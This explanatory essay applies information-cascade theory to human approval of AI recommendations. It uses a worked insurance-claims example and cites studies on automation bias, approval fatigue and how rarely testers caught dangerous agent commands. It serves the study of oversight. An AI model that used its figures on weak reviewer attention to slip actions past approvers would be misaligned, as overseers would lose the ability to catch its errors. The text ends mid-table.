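# Information Cascades Between AI Assistants and Human Approvers

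## Information cascades and loops of AI advice and human approval

An information cascade occurs when people who decide one after another stop using their own evidence because earlier choices outweigh it. Each person may be reasoning well, but a choice made this way gives the next person no new information. A long run of identical decisions can therefore rest on what the first two or three people knew, and if their evidence was misleading, the whole run is wrong. Economists developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain fads, fashions and booms. It is also relevant to a newer arrangement in which an AI system recommends a decision, a person approves it, and the approval influences later decisions.

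A human approver is usually there to catch the AI's mistakes, and how many she catches depends on whether she brings evidence of her own. Her approval adds evidence if she checks the case independently, but not if she reasonably trusts the AI more than her own impression and defers to it. The record looks the same in both cases, so approvals can accumulate and seem increasingly convincing even when no one has learned anything new.

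### The basic model

Two papers from 1992 independently describe the core idea. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates it with 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers her tip from her choice. It cancels out his own tip for B, so he relies on the 51 percent and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

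Banerjee's formal model is more elaborate. It has a continuous range of options, exactly one of which is right, and some people receive no tip at all. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simpler model with two possible states of the world and two possible choices, and most later work starts from it.

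An insurance office can illustrate an information cascade, at first without any AI. Suppose that claims handlers receive a series of water damage claims for one model of dishwasher. Either a valve burst in every case, which the policy covers, or a seal wore out slowly in every case, which the policy excludes. The right decision is therefore the same for every claim, either to pay or to hold. The two causes are equally likely at the outset. Each handler gets one claim and a private signal about the cause, which comes from the photographs and plumber's note in the file. The signal points to the true cause with probability q, which is greater than one half, and the signals are independent given the true cause. Handlers see every earlier decision but none of the earlier files. They want only to be right and gain nothing by agreeing with a colleague.

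The example below also needs a rule for ties. As in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), a person whose evidence is exactly balanced follows their own signal.

### Likelihood ratios and log-odds

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. At q = 0.7, a file that points to the valve turns up 70 percent of the time if the valve is to blame and 30 percent of the time if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio. Even odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 70 percent.

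Multiplying gets clumsy with many observations, so it is easier to take logarithms and add. The log-odds of a hypothesis are the logarithm of its odds: zero at fifty-fifty, positive when the hypothesis is more likely true than false, negative when it is less likely. Each independent signal then moves the total up or down by the same step,

$$L = \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is 0.85 at q = 0.7. A signal for the valve and a signal for the seal cancel exactly.

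### The first four deciders

The survey names its first four deciders Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Ann has only her own file and does what it suggests, so everyone after her can infer her signal from her decision. If she pays, they can infer that her file suggested paying.

Bob starts from +0.85. If his file also points to the valve, he reaches +1.69 and pays. If it points to the seal, he returns to zero, follows his file under the tie rule, and holds. Either way, his decision reveals his signal, as Ann's did. Suppose he also pays.

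Carol now starts from +1.69. A file that points to the seal lowers this to +0.85, so the odds still favour paying by 7 to 3. Carol is in a cascade because she pays regardless of what her file shows, and she is right to, given what she knows.

Dan can work out that Carol would have paid in either case, so her payment has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero. He therefore starts from +1.69, as she did, and so does everyone after him.

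| Decider | Earlier decisions | Log-odds from the record | If own file says "valve" | If own file says "seal" | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | none | 0 | +0.85, pays | −0.85, holds | her signal |
| Bob | pay | +0.85 | +1.69, pays | 0, tie, holds | his signal |
| Carol | pay, pay | +1.69 | +2.54, pays | +0.85, pays | nothing |
| Dan | pay, pay, pay | +1.69 | +2.54, pays | +0.85, pays | nothing |

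The outcome depends on how far one kind of signal leads the other. With a lead of one, an opposing file creates a tie, and the person follows the file. With a lead of two, an opposing file only cuts the lead to one, so the decision doesn't change. If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out, leaving Carol in the position Ann was in and Dan in Bob's.

### How often everyone ends up wrong

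Because a disagreement resets the process, it is enough to take the handlers in pairs. A pair gets two correct signals with probability q², two wrong ones with probability (1−q)², and one of each with probability 2q(1−q). At q = 0.7 these come to 49, 9 and 42 percent. The first pair that agrees settles the matter for good. Adding up the chances that this pair is a wrong one, over all the resets that might come before it, gives

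$$(1-q)^2\left[1 + 2q(1-q) + \big(2q(1-q)\big)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}.$$

At q = 0.7 that is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5 percent. On average, only three or four people act on their own files before a cascade begins, and the chance that none has begun after ten handlers is about 1.3 percent.

The cascade's error rate of 15.5 percent is lower than a lone handler's 30 percent, but much higher than the office could achieve by pooling what all its handlers know. If handlers voted without seeing one another's decisions, the majority would be wrong 16.3 percent of the time with five handlers, 12.6 percent with seven, and almost never with 101. A cascade of a thousand handlers is therefore only slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five independent ones. The outcome also depends on the order in which the files arrive. Two valve files followed by two seal files lead everyone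 to pay, while the same four files in the opposite order lead everyone to hold.

The exact figure depends on what a person does when the evidence is balanced. If they follow their own signal, the final choice is wrong 15.5 percent of the time. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues have the person toss a coin instead, which raises the error rate to about 24.7 percent at the same accuracy. Under the coin-toss rule, Bob might pay after Ann even with a seal file in front of him, so two payments in a row are weaker evidence than before, but they still start a cascade. The qualitative result holds under either rule, and also with richer signals, as long as the number of possible signal values is finite.

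### Herds, conformity and cascading failures

Herding means that many people in a row make the same choice, whether or not their own evidence could still have changed it. Economists use the term inconsistently, and Banerjee's "herd behavior" is essentially what others call a cascade. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, separated the two ideas: "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must."

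Suppose the files vary in quality. Most contain a blurry photograph, but occasionally one contains a laboratory report that nearly proves the cause, and there is no upper limit on how strong such a report can be. After a hundred payments, the record is strong evidence for paying, but a handler with a strong enough report against the valve would still hold, so nobody is in a cascade. As the record grows, reports strong enough to overturn it become rarer, and eventually every handler makes the same choice. In this setting the herd settles on the correct choice. Wrong herds arise only when the strength of private signals is limited.

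The distinction matters when reading a record of approvals. Each further payment adds a little evidence if the herd is not in a cascade, because one more handler looked and found nothing decisive, and adds none if it is. The records can be identical in both cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey that data cannot settle which model applies either, because very rare, very strong signals are indistinguishable in practice from signals that do not exist.

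People also agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. The 1992 paper lists sanctions against those who deviate, direct benefits from doing what others do, and a preference for conforming. A handler who thinks a claim should be held but pays it because her manager dislikes dissent is conforming. Carol, by contrast, believes that paying is right and would say so in an anonymous survey. Conformity and cascades also respond differently to new information. Pressure to conform tends to grow as more people join in, whereas a cascade is no stronger after a thousand decisions than after three, and in the basic model one modest piece of public information can break it. Real offices will often contain both, which makes a series of approvals even harder to interpret.

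Engineers use a similar term, "cascading failure", for a different process, such as when one line in a power grid fails and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overload and fail too. That process involves no beliefs or inference. In an information cascade, every component works as it should, but the sequence of decisions stops passing on information.

### The approval loop

The insurance office could add an AI assistant that recommends paying or holding each claim. A staff member, the approver, would accept or reject each recommendation, and the company would keep approved claims as precedents. This would be an approval loop, a process in which approvals of AI recommendations influence later recommendations or later approvals.

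Parts of this arrangement already exist. In *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, the insurer Allianz describes Project Nemo, in which seven specialised AI agents take a simple claim through steps such as the coverage check and fraud detection, and a person makes the final payout decision. Allianz says that a claims handler verifies the recommendations of its Insurance Copilot before making the final decision. Such arrangements become loops only when the human decision comes back as an input, which can happen by three routes.

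In the most familiar route, earlier approvals reach later reviewers. For example, a handler opens a dishwasher claim and sees that colleagues have approved fourteen like it. The 1992 models describe this route, and Carol's reasoning applies to it directly.

An approval can also enter the AI's context, the text a model reads before it answers, such as instructions, documents and past cases. *Decision Context* (2026) compares several ways of giving an AI agent a memory of earlier decisions. One of them puts the most relevant precedents at the start of the agent's instructions, along with how often people had corrected each type of action. An assistant built this way would recommend paying the fifteenth dishwasher claim partly because staff had approved the previous fourteen.

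The context may contain an approval that no one gave. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a case in which an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors over celebrity-read editions. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired, but the memory software still stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks as the user's own. The equivalent in an insurance office would be a precedent that no one had approved, and someone reading the memory later would have no way to tell.

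The remaining route is through training, where a developer can collect approved recommendations, treat them as examples of good work, and adjust the model's parameters to produce more like them. Past approvals then influence claims that only loosely resemble the old ones, and this influence remains after someone deletes the precedents. It is also much harder to trace, because no file records which approvals produced a given behavior.

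### Where the loop departs from the model

The central assumption, that later people see a decision but not the grounds for it, carries over well. A handler who is 51 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure both press the same approve button. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain why this coarseness matters. If each person could instead choose any point on a continuous scale, such as a probability, then under ordinary conditions even a small difference in evidence would show in the choice. Later people could recover every signal, and no cascade would form. Software could in principle record more than a verdict. Allianz announced in January 2026 that it was working with the AI company Anthropic on systems that log every decision together with its rationale and data source. Whether such a log restores the missing evidence depends on whose rationale it holds, because the AI's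 reasons are still only one set of reasons even if they are stored fourteen times.

Other features do not carry over. First, the sequence no longer starts from an empty record, because the AI's recommendation comes before any human judgment. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an AI prediction that everyone in the sequence sees and that enters the sum of log-odds once, as the starting point. If the AI is more accurate than a single approver, that starting point outweighs the evidence in any one approver's file, and the cascade begins with the first person. The 1992 paper had already shown that when the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows.

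Suppose the AI is right about the dishwashers with probability 0.8, while handlers stay at 0.7. Its recommendation carries a log-odds weight of 1.39, compared with 0.85 for a file, so every approver accepts it and the whole office is wrong 20 percent of the time. Without the AI, the long-run error rate was 15.5 percent. The first four handlers gain from the advice, because without it they would have been wrong between 22 and 30 percent of the time. From the fifth onward, handlers would have done better without it, even though the AI is more accurate than any of them individually. This assumes that approvers weigh the evidence correctly, which people in experiments often fail to do.

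The model also assumes that each person decides once, on a fresh and independent signal, but an office approver may judge forty claims in a week. If she has misread the exclusion for worn seals, she will repeat the mistake in all forty. Suppose that Ann handles the first two dishwasher claims without AI, and that a single misunderstanding would spoil both decisions. If the record doesn't show names, a later handler can't tell that both decisions are Ann's. A handler who takes them for two separate judgments sees a lead of two and follows it. The cascade then rests on one signal and is wrong 30 percent of the time. However, an approver who sees many cases has a chance to learn from how they turn out, which nobody in the basic model can do.

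The biggest difference from Ann's case is that the AI may respond to approvals. Ann decides only once, while the assistant makes a recommendation on every claim. If it reads precedents, its fifteenth recommendation partly reflects fourteen approvals that themselves reflected its first recommendation. An approver who treats the fifteenth recommendation as a new opinion counts the same evidence again.

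Language models can react to a record of earlier choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose among 48 newly generated songs, based on titles and lyrics, and recommend the ones they liked. In some runs, each new agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far, and in others it saw no counts. Seeing the counts shifted the recommendations of all 13 models. The average shift was about nine times that of people in an earlier music experiment when the songs were listed in random order, and about four times when the most recommended songs came first. For every model, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the runs without counts did.

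The comparison with humans is rough because the songs and the task were different. A song also has no correct answer, unlike a dishwasher claim. The effect was weaker in models that scored higher on a general capability index, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the sorted condition. The experiment therefore does not measure how large the effect would be for an insurance assistant reading precedents, but it does rule out treating the AI as a source of evidence that stays the same however many approvals accumulate.

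## What one approval is worth as evidence

The arithmetic that weighs a claims file also weighs an approval. Call a recommendation sound if it is right and faulty if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{faulty})}.$$

For an approver who accepts every recommendation, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1, as it was for Carol's payment.

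Suppose the AI's recommendation is right with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A handler has a file that is 70 percent reliable, and she approves only when it agrees with the AI. Her approval then has the same likelihood ratio as the file, 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. It raises the odds to about 9.3 to 1, a probability of about 90 percent. If she approves regardless of the file, the probability stays at 80 percent.

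The ratio cannot be worked out from the approval rate alone. Suppose 3 percent of recommendations are faulty. A perfect reviewer approves 97 percent of all recommendations, but so does a reviewer who rejects 3 percent at random. Approval from the perfect reviewer proves that a recommendation is sound, while approval from the random one is no evidence at all. Telling the two reviewers apart requires cases with a known right answer.

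### The Claude Code test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides a rare direct measurement of the fraction's denominator. Claude Code is a programming agent that, in its manual mode, asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

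Anthropic gives no approval rate for the safe commands in this test. If we assume for illustration that testers approved all of them, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.864, or about 1.16, which adds 0.146 to the log-odds. A file of accuracy 0.7 adds 0.847, so about six independent approvals equal one file. At the 5 percent catch rate, the ratio is only 1.05, and about seventeen approvals equal one file.

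Fourteen approvals of similar dishwasher claims are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the approvers were independent and as attentive as the average tester, the approvals would be worth between two and three files. If the approvers were all late in a long session, the fourteen would be worth less than one file.

Even these figures overstate what an approval is worth, because people sometimes reject safe commands too. If testers refused 3 percent of them, the late-session ratio would fall to 0.97/0.95, and one file would be worth about 41 approvals. A rejection would be much more informative than an approval. At the average catch rate, it would be 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one, and would outweigh about thirteen approvals. An office that keeps only approved claims as precedents therefore loses the information in its rejections, which are the stronger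 evidence.

The study's setting limits how far its numbers generalize. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. The same article announces that an automated check called auto mode will replace most permission prompts by default, and reports that it blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was more reserved in an earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported that the check had missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped. The company called the check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The 13.6 percent therefore describes how people ordinarily click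 through prompts and is weak evidence of what a careful reviewer can do.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of permission prompts in real use, and that many set standing rules that skip the prompts. Yet they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do not simply defer to Claude. Plans come up less often than commands, are easier to read, and concern what the user wants, which the user knows well. The comparison is loose, though, because a user can reject a safe plan as a matter of taste.

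### Approvals that carry more

Other experiments have measured both approval rates in the ratio, and their ratios are higher. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds allowed or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant in a simulated day. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions and 40.3 percent of the others. The ratio is 2.3, almost exactly the ratio for one file of accuracy 0.7.

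These participants had advantages over the Claude Code testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave people a reason to keep checking. Even so, the value of an approval varied widely with the type of fault. About 88 percent of participants allowed an uninvited call to the airport, which gives a ratio of only 1.07. Only 21 percent allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which gives a ratio of 4.6.

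In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence approvers saw. In one example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent built the report from raw invoice rows that the user had said not to share. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each of four interfaces, each judged twelve proposals, half of them unsafe. The first interface showed only a short description of the next action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also included the user's original instruction and a full log. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, with a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the pending action.

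| Study and condition | Sound proposals approved | Faulty proposals approved | Ratio | Approvals equal to one file of accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 100% (assumed) | about 95% | 1.05 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic, all sessions | 100% (assumed) | 86.4% | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.67 | 1.7 |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.33 | 1.0 |
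| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.69 | 0.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, log with connecting sentence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.55 | 0.7 |

Better evidence raised the worth of an approval from less than one file to more than one. Most of the gain came from the added information. The further gain from the connecting sentence could be chance, because the study was small and the analysis was exploratory.

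### Why people approve almost everything

A low ratio can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An office can find the cause by changing one thing at a time, such as hiding the AI's advice until the approver has judged the case, cutting her workload, or giving her better evidence of her own.

The approver may be in a **rational cascade**, where, like Carol, she is right to set her own file aside, here because the AI is more reliable. She would still defer with a lighter workload, and better evidence would change her mind only if it crossed the deference threshold, the point at which the AI's recommendation outweighs one approver's private evidence. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, improving the files from 70 to 79 percent accuracy leaves every approval worthless as evidence. At 81 percent, she starts to reject whenever her file disagrees, and the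 ratio of her approvals jumps from 1 to about 4.3. Hiding the AI's advice would make her follow her file, but with files at 70 percent accuracy, her error rate would rise from 20 to 30 percent.

The Claude Code result doesn't fit this account neatly, because anyone who read the dangerous command had strong evidence against it. But in the basic model each person receives a signal without effort, while reading a prompt takes effort. A tester who has seen fifty harmless commands may reasonably expect the next to be harmless too, and so not read it.

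**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Some of the trust that followed was therefore reasonable, and the experiment cannot separate bias from a rational cascade.

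*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI. Each teacher judged only one exercise and had a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so neither a heavy workload nor weak evidence could explain much of the result. When the fair grade was 8, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 chose grades that were 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average. The AI label increased that gap by about 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no detectable difference. The AI label therefore has a modest effect that depends on the direction of the error and adds to the larger effect of seeing any grade already on the page.

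Hiding the AI's advice removes that pull. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose without suggestions, but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90 percent of the time. The same difference would appear if they had rationally trusted the AI or feared overruling it, so hiding the advice shows that it influences people, but not why. Giving approvers better evidence is more useful for identifying the reason, because a biased approver gives that evidence too little weight and may keep approving when it is strong enough that a rational one would stop.

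**Approval fatigue.** People who face too many prompts stop paying attention to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents working on files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had automatic approval on, which some people choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an alert user had little to judge by.

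Either fatigue or growing trust could explain why the Claude Code catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A break in the middle of the session would help distinguish fatigue from trust, since rest restores attention but does not erase what a tester has learned about the agent. Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the misses, because 83 percent of testers missed the command even early on.

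A smaller workload should raise a tired approver's catch rate, but better evidence may not if it takes longer to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the most effective display, which participants rated as much more demanding. Each participant made only twelve decisions, and someone with a hundred to make might stop reading the display. Hiding the AI's advice would remove the easy option of agreeing with it. A tired approver would still make mistakes, but they would match the AI's mistakes less often.

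An approver who believes the AI is wrong may approve anyway for fear of blame, because a mistake made against its advice would be worse for her than one made by following it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this as an extra loss that applies only when a person departs from the recommendation and is wrong. They suggest that it could come from audits, possible backlash, or a psychological aversion to losses measured against the recommended choice.

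In the insurance office, let wrongly paying and wrongly holding a claim each cost 1, and let an error against the AI's advice cost an extra Δ. The approver then rejects the recommendation only if

$$P(\text{AI is wrong}) > \frac{1+\Delta}{2+\Delta}.$$

With no extra loss, the threshold is one half. If an error made by going against the AI carries double the loss (Δ = 1), the threshold rises to two thirds. Suppose the AI is right 65 percent of the time and the handler's own file is right 70 percent of the time. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong is about 56 percent. The handler would reject the recommendation if there were no penalty, but the penalty leads her to approve it even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Her approval then has a ratio of 1, as in a rational cascade, but here the AI is less accurate than her file.

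The penalty for overriding the assistant can also depend on what it recommended. An insurer may ask harder questions about a bad payment made against a "hold" recommendation than about a good payment delayed against a "pay" recommendation. Approvers would then have more reason to go along with "hold", so their approvals of "hold" would be weaker evidence than their approvals of "pay".

Research on malpractice suggests that the fear has some basis. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality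 that the AI had found. These studies measured jurors' verdicts, so they do not show how often doctors give in to the AI because they expect such verdicts.

Hiding the AI's advice from a fearful approver removes the penalty for overruling it, because she has no advice to overrule. A lighter workload doesn't help. Better evidence does, as in a rational cascade, but it has to be stronger. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and Δ = 1, a file must be more than 89 percent reliable to change her decision, compared with 80 percent without the penalty. Her private opinion would also differ from her recorded one, so asking her anonymously could reveal the problem.

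| Cause | AI's advice hidden | Workload cut | Private evidence strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cascade | Decisions follow the file | No change | No change up to the deference threshold, then a jump |
| Automation bias | Fewer errors copied from the AI | Little change | Some improvement, but less than the evidence warrants |
| Approval fatigue | Careless errors remain, but match the AI's less often | More faults caught | Improvement only if the evidence is quick to use |
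| Fear of blame | Decisions follow beliefs | No change | A jump, but at a higher threshold |

An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, bears on several of these causes. They asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a mistake, and this group flagged fewer mistakes. Many office systems similarly take one click to approve but require a written reason to reject. Accuracy barely changed because the group also raised fewer false alarms. Both the top and the bottom of the approval fraction rose, which is another reason not to judge an approval's evidential value by the approval rate.

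A purely rational account explains the other results poorly. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this had no clear effect on how they treated the next seven. Someone who noticed three errors in a row should have trusted the AI less. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. Attitudes towards AI best predicted how many errors people caught, with sceptics catching more than people who favoured it. This is consistent with automation bias, but it could also be that people honestly disagree about how reliable AI is. The experiment has little bearing on fatigue or blame, since the task had only ten tables and nobody faced consequences for overruling the AI. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors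 the advice caused.

### Measuring the ratio

A company can estimate the ratio for its own approvers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. The insurer would take old claims whose cause a laboratory has since established, attach a faulty recommendation to some and a sound one to others, and add them to the normal queue. The ratio is the share of sound recommendations that handlers approve divided by the share of faulty ones they approve. The insurer must withdraw the seeded claims before any are paid or added to the precedents, or the test would feed errors into the loop.

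The number of seeded errors depends on the precision required. For an expected catch rate *p* and a margin of error *d* at 95 percent confidence, the usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.14 \times 0.86}{0.05^2} \approx 185$$

at a catch rate of 14 percent and a margin of 5 points. With twenty handlers judging forty claims a week each, and one claim in fifty seeded, that takes about twelve weeks. The result is still rough. A catch rate between 9 and 19 percent means that anywhere from four to nine approvals equal one file. A margin of 2 points would require more than 1,150 seeded errors.

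The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which they are not if a few handlers supply all of them. Suppose five handlers each receive 37 seeded errors, and results from the same handler have a correlation of only 0.1. The 185 results then carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, so it is better to spread the errors over many handlers. Seeding errors more densely would finish the test sooner, but handlers who see mistakes often may become more watchful than usual.

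In a blind re-review, a second person judges a random sample of real claims, rather than artificial cases, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision. The insurer then counts how many of the recommendations that turn out to be faulty the first handler had approved. The review has to be blind because, as Beck and colleagues warn, agreement among reviewers who all saw the same AI suggestion can overstate the quality of their work.

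This method becomes expensive when errors are rare. If 20 percent of recommendations are faulty, the insurer needs about 925 re-reviews to find 185 faulty ones. If 2 percent are faulty, it needs 9,250. The second reviewer must also be much better than an ordinary handler. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the re-reviewer only 70 percent, just 37 percent of the recommendations that the re-reviewer calls faulty are faulty, and the insurer would blame the first handler for approving many sound ones. A specialist or a laboratory test has to settle the disputed cases.

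Seeded errors take less work, but they may not resemble the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that came from misunderstanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. An insurer that seeded wrong policy numbers would measure a high catch rate but learn little about how often approvers catch misread exclusions for worn seals.

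The errors that matter most are the ones the AI fails to recognise, and people may be worse at catching those. In the Claude Code test, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of these, or about 5 percent. They caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that an average catch rate can overstate how well an approver finds what an automated system missed. An insurer can estimate this rate better by seeding mistakes that its own assistant has made, which it can collect from blind re-review.

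## When every reviewer sees the same AI recommendation

An AI recommendation that every approver sees is a shared signal. Lu and colleagues developed their model of such signals for social media, where a platform shows everyone the same AI label on a news story and later readers can see earlier readers' verdicts. In the insurance office, the assistant makes one recommendation for the whole series of dishwasher claims, and that recommendation is right with probability α. Approvers then decide in turn as before, each with a file that is right with probability q. The model assumes that, given the true cause, the files are independent of the AI's recommendation.

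### The deference threshold

Suppose the AI recommends paying. Every approver then starts from log-odds of $L_\alpha = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ in favour of paying, and her own file adds or subtracts $L_q = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. If her file points to the seal, her total is

$$L_\alpha - L_q,$$

which is positive whenever α is greater than q. The first approver then pays whatever her file shows, as does everyone after her, and no private evidence ever reaches the record. When α equals q the evidence balances exactly. Lu and colleagues break that tie in the AI's favour, so they write the condition as α ≥ q.

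The ratio $L_\alpha/L_q$ is the number of files that would provide as much evidence as the recommendation. With files of accuracy 0.7, an AI that is right 80 percent of the time provides as much evidence as 1.64 files, and one that is right 90 percent of the time provides as much as 2.59. An office with a thousand handlers has far more evidence in its files, but each handler compares the recommendation with only one file, so everyone defers as soon as the recommendation provides more evidence than a single file.

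The threshold shifts with the base rate. If 60 percent of such claims are valid, an approver leans towards paying before she has read anything. She will accept every "pay" from an AI that is about 61 percent accurate, even though her own files are 70 percent accurate. The AI has to be about 78 percent accurate before she will accept every "hold". Approvers may therefore accept the usual recommendation without checking it but still check the unusual one.

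An assistant's confidence score can be above the threshold in one case and below it in the next. If the prior odds are even and the scores are accurate, a reviewer would go by their own reading of the file when the score is 65 percent, but would follow the recommendation at 75 percent whatever the file suggested.

The threshold depends on how accurate approvers believe the AI is. If they believe it is right 80 percent of the time, they all defer, even if the true figure is 55 percent. Real people vary more than this. In the news story data that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression.

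### Preservation and correction

Suppose approvers think the AI is only 60 percent accurate, so its recommendation to pay is worth 0.41 on the log-odds scale. If the first approver's file agrees, she pays and the log-odds rise to 1.25. No single file can reverse that, so a cascade of payments begins. If her file disagrees, she holds and the log-odds fall to −0.44. The second approver also follows his file. If he pays, the log-odds return to 0.41 and the process starts again. If he holds, they fall to −1.29 and a cascade of holds begins. Starting from 0.41, a cascade of payments therefore takes only one agreeing file, while a cascade of holds takes two opposing files in a row.

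Let p be the probability that a file agrees with the AI, and u the probability that the office ends up following the AI. Either the first file agrees, or the first disagrees, the second agrees and everything starts over. So

$$u = p + (1-p)\,p\,u, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u = \frac{p}{1-p+p^2}.$$

When the AI is right, a file agrees with it with probability q. When the AI is wrong, a file agrees with probability 1−q. Preservation, the chance that the office ends up right when the AI was right, and correction, the chance that it ends up right when the AI was wrong, are therefore

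$$\text{preservation} = \frac{q}{1-q+q^2}, \qquad \text{correction} = \frac{q^2}{1-q+q^2}.$$

At q = 0.7, they are about 0.89 and 0.62. Above the deference threshold, they are 1 and 0 because the office always repeats the AI.

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but they are no easier to correct, because neither formula contains α. Once the AI's accuracy crosses the threshold, preservation rises by 11 points and correction falls by 62.

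*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes this conflict more generally. Jury theorems show that the majority of a large group is almost certainly right if the voters are independent and each is better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that these two conditions conflict with each other. In the insurance office, for example, deferring to an AI that is right 80 percent of the time raises each approver's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, but it also makes every approver wrong whenever the AI is wrong.

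The office's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and every approver defers to it, the office is also right 80 percent of the time. If approvers treat the same AI as weak evidence, worth less than one file, the office's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.886 + 0.2 × 0.620, or about 83 percent. The table shows the long-run accuracy at q = 0.7.

| AI accuracy | Worth in files | Everyone defers | Everyone treats the AI as weak evidence |
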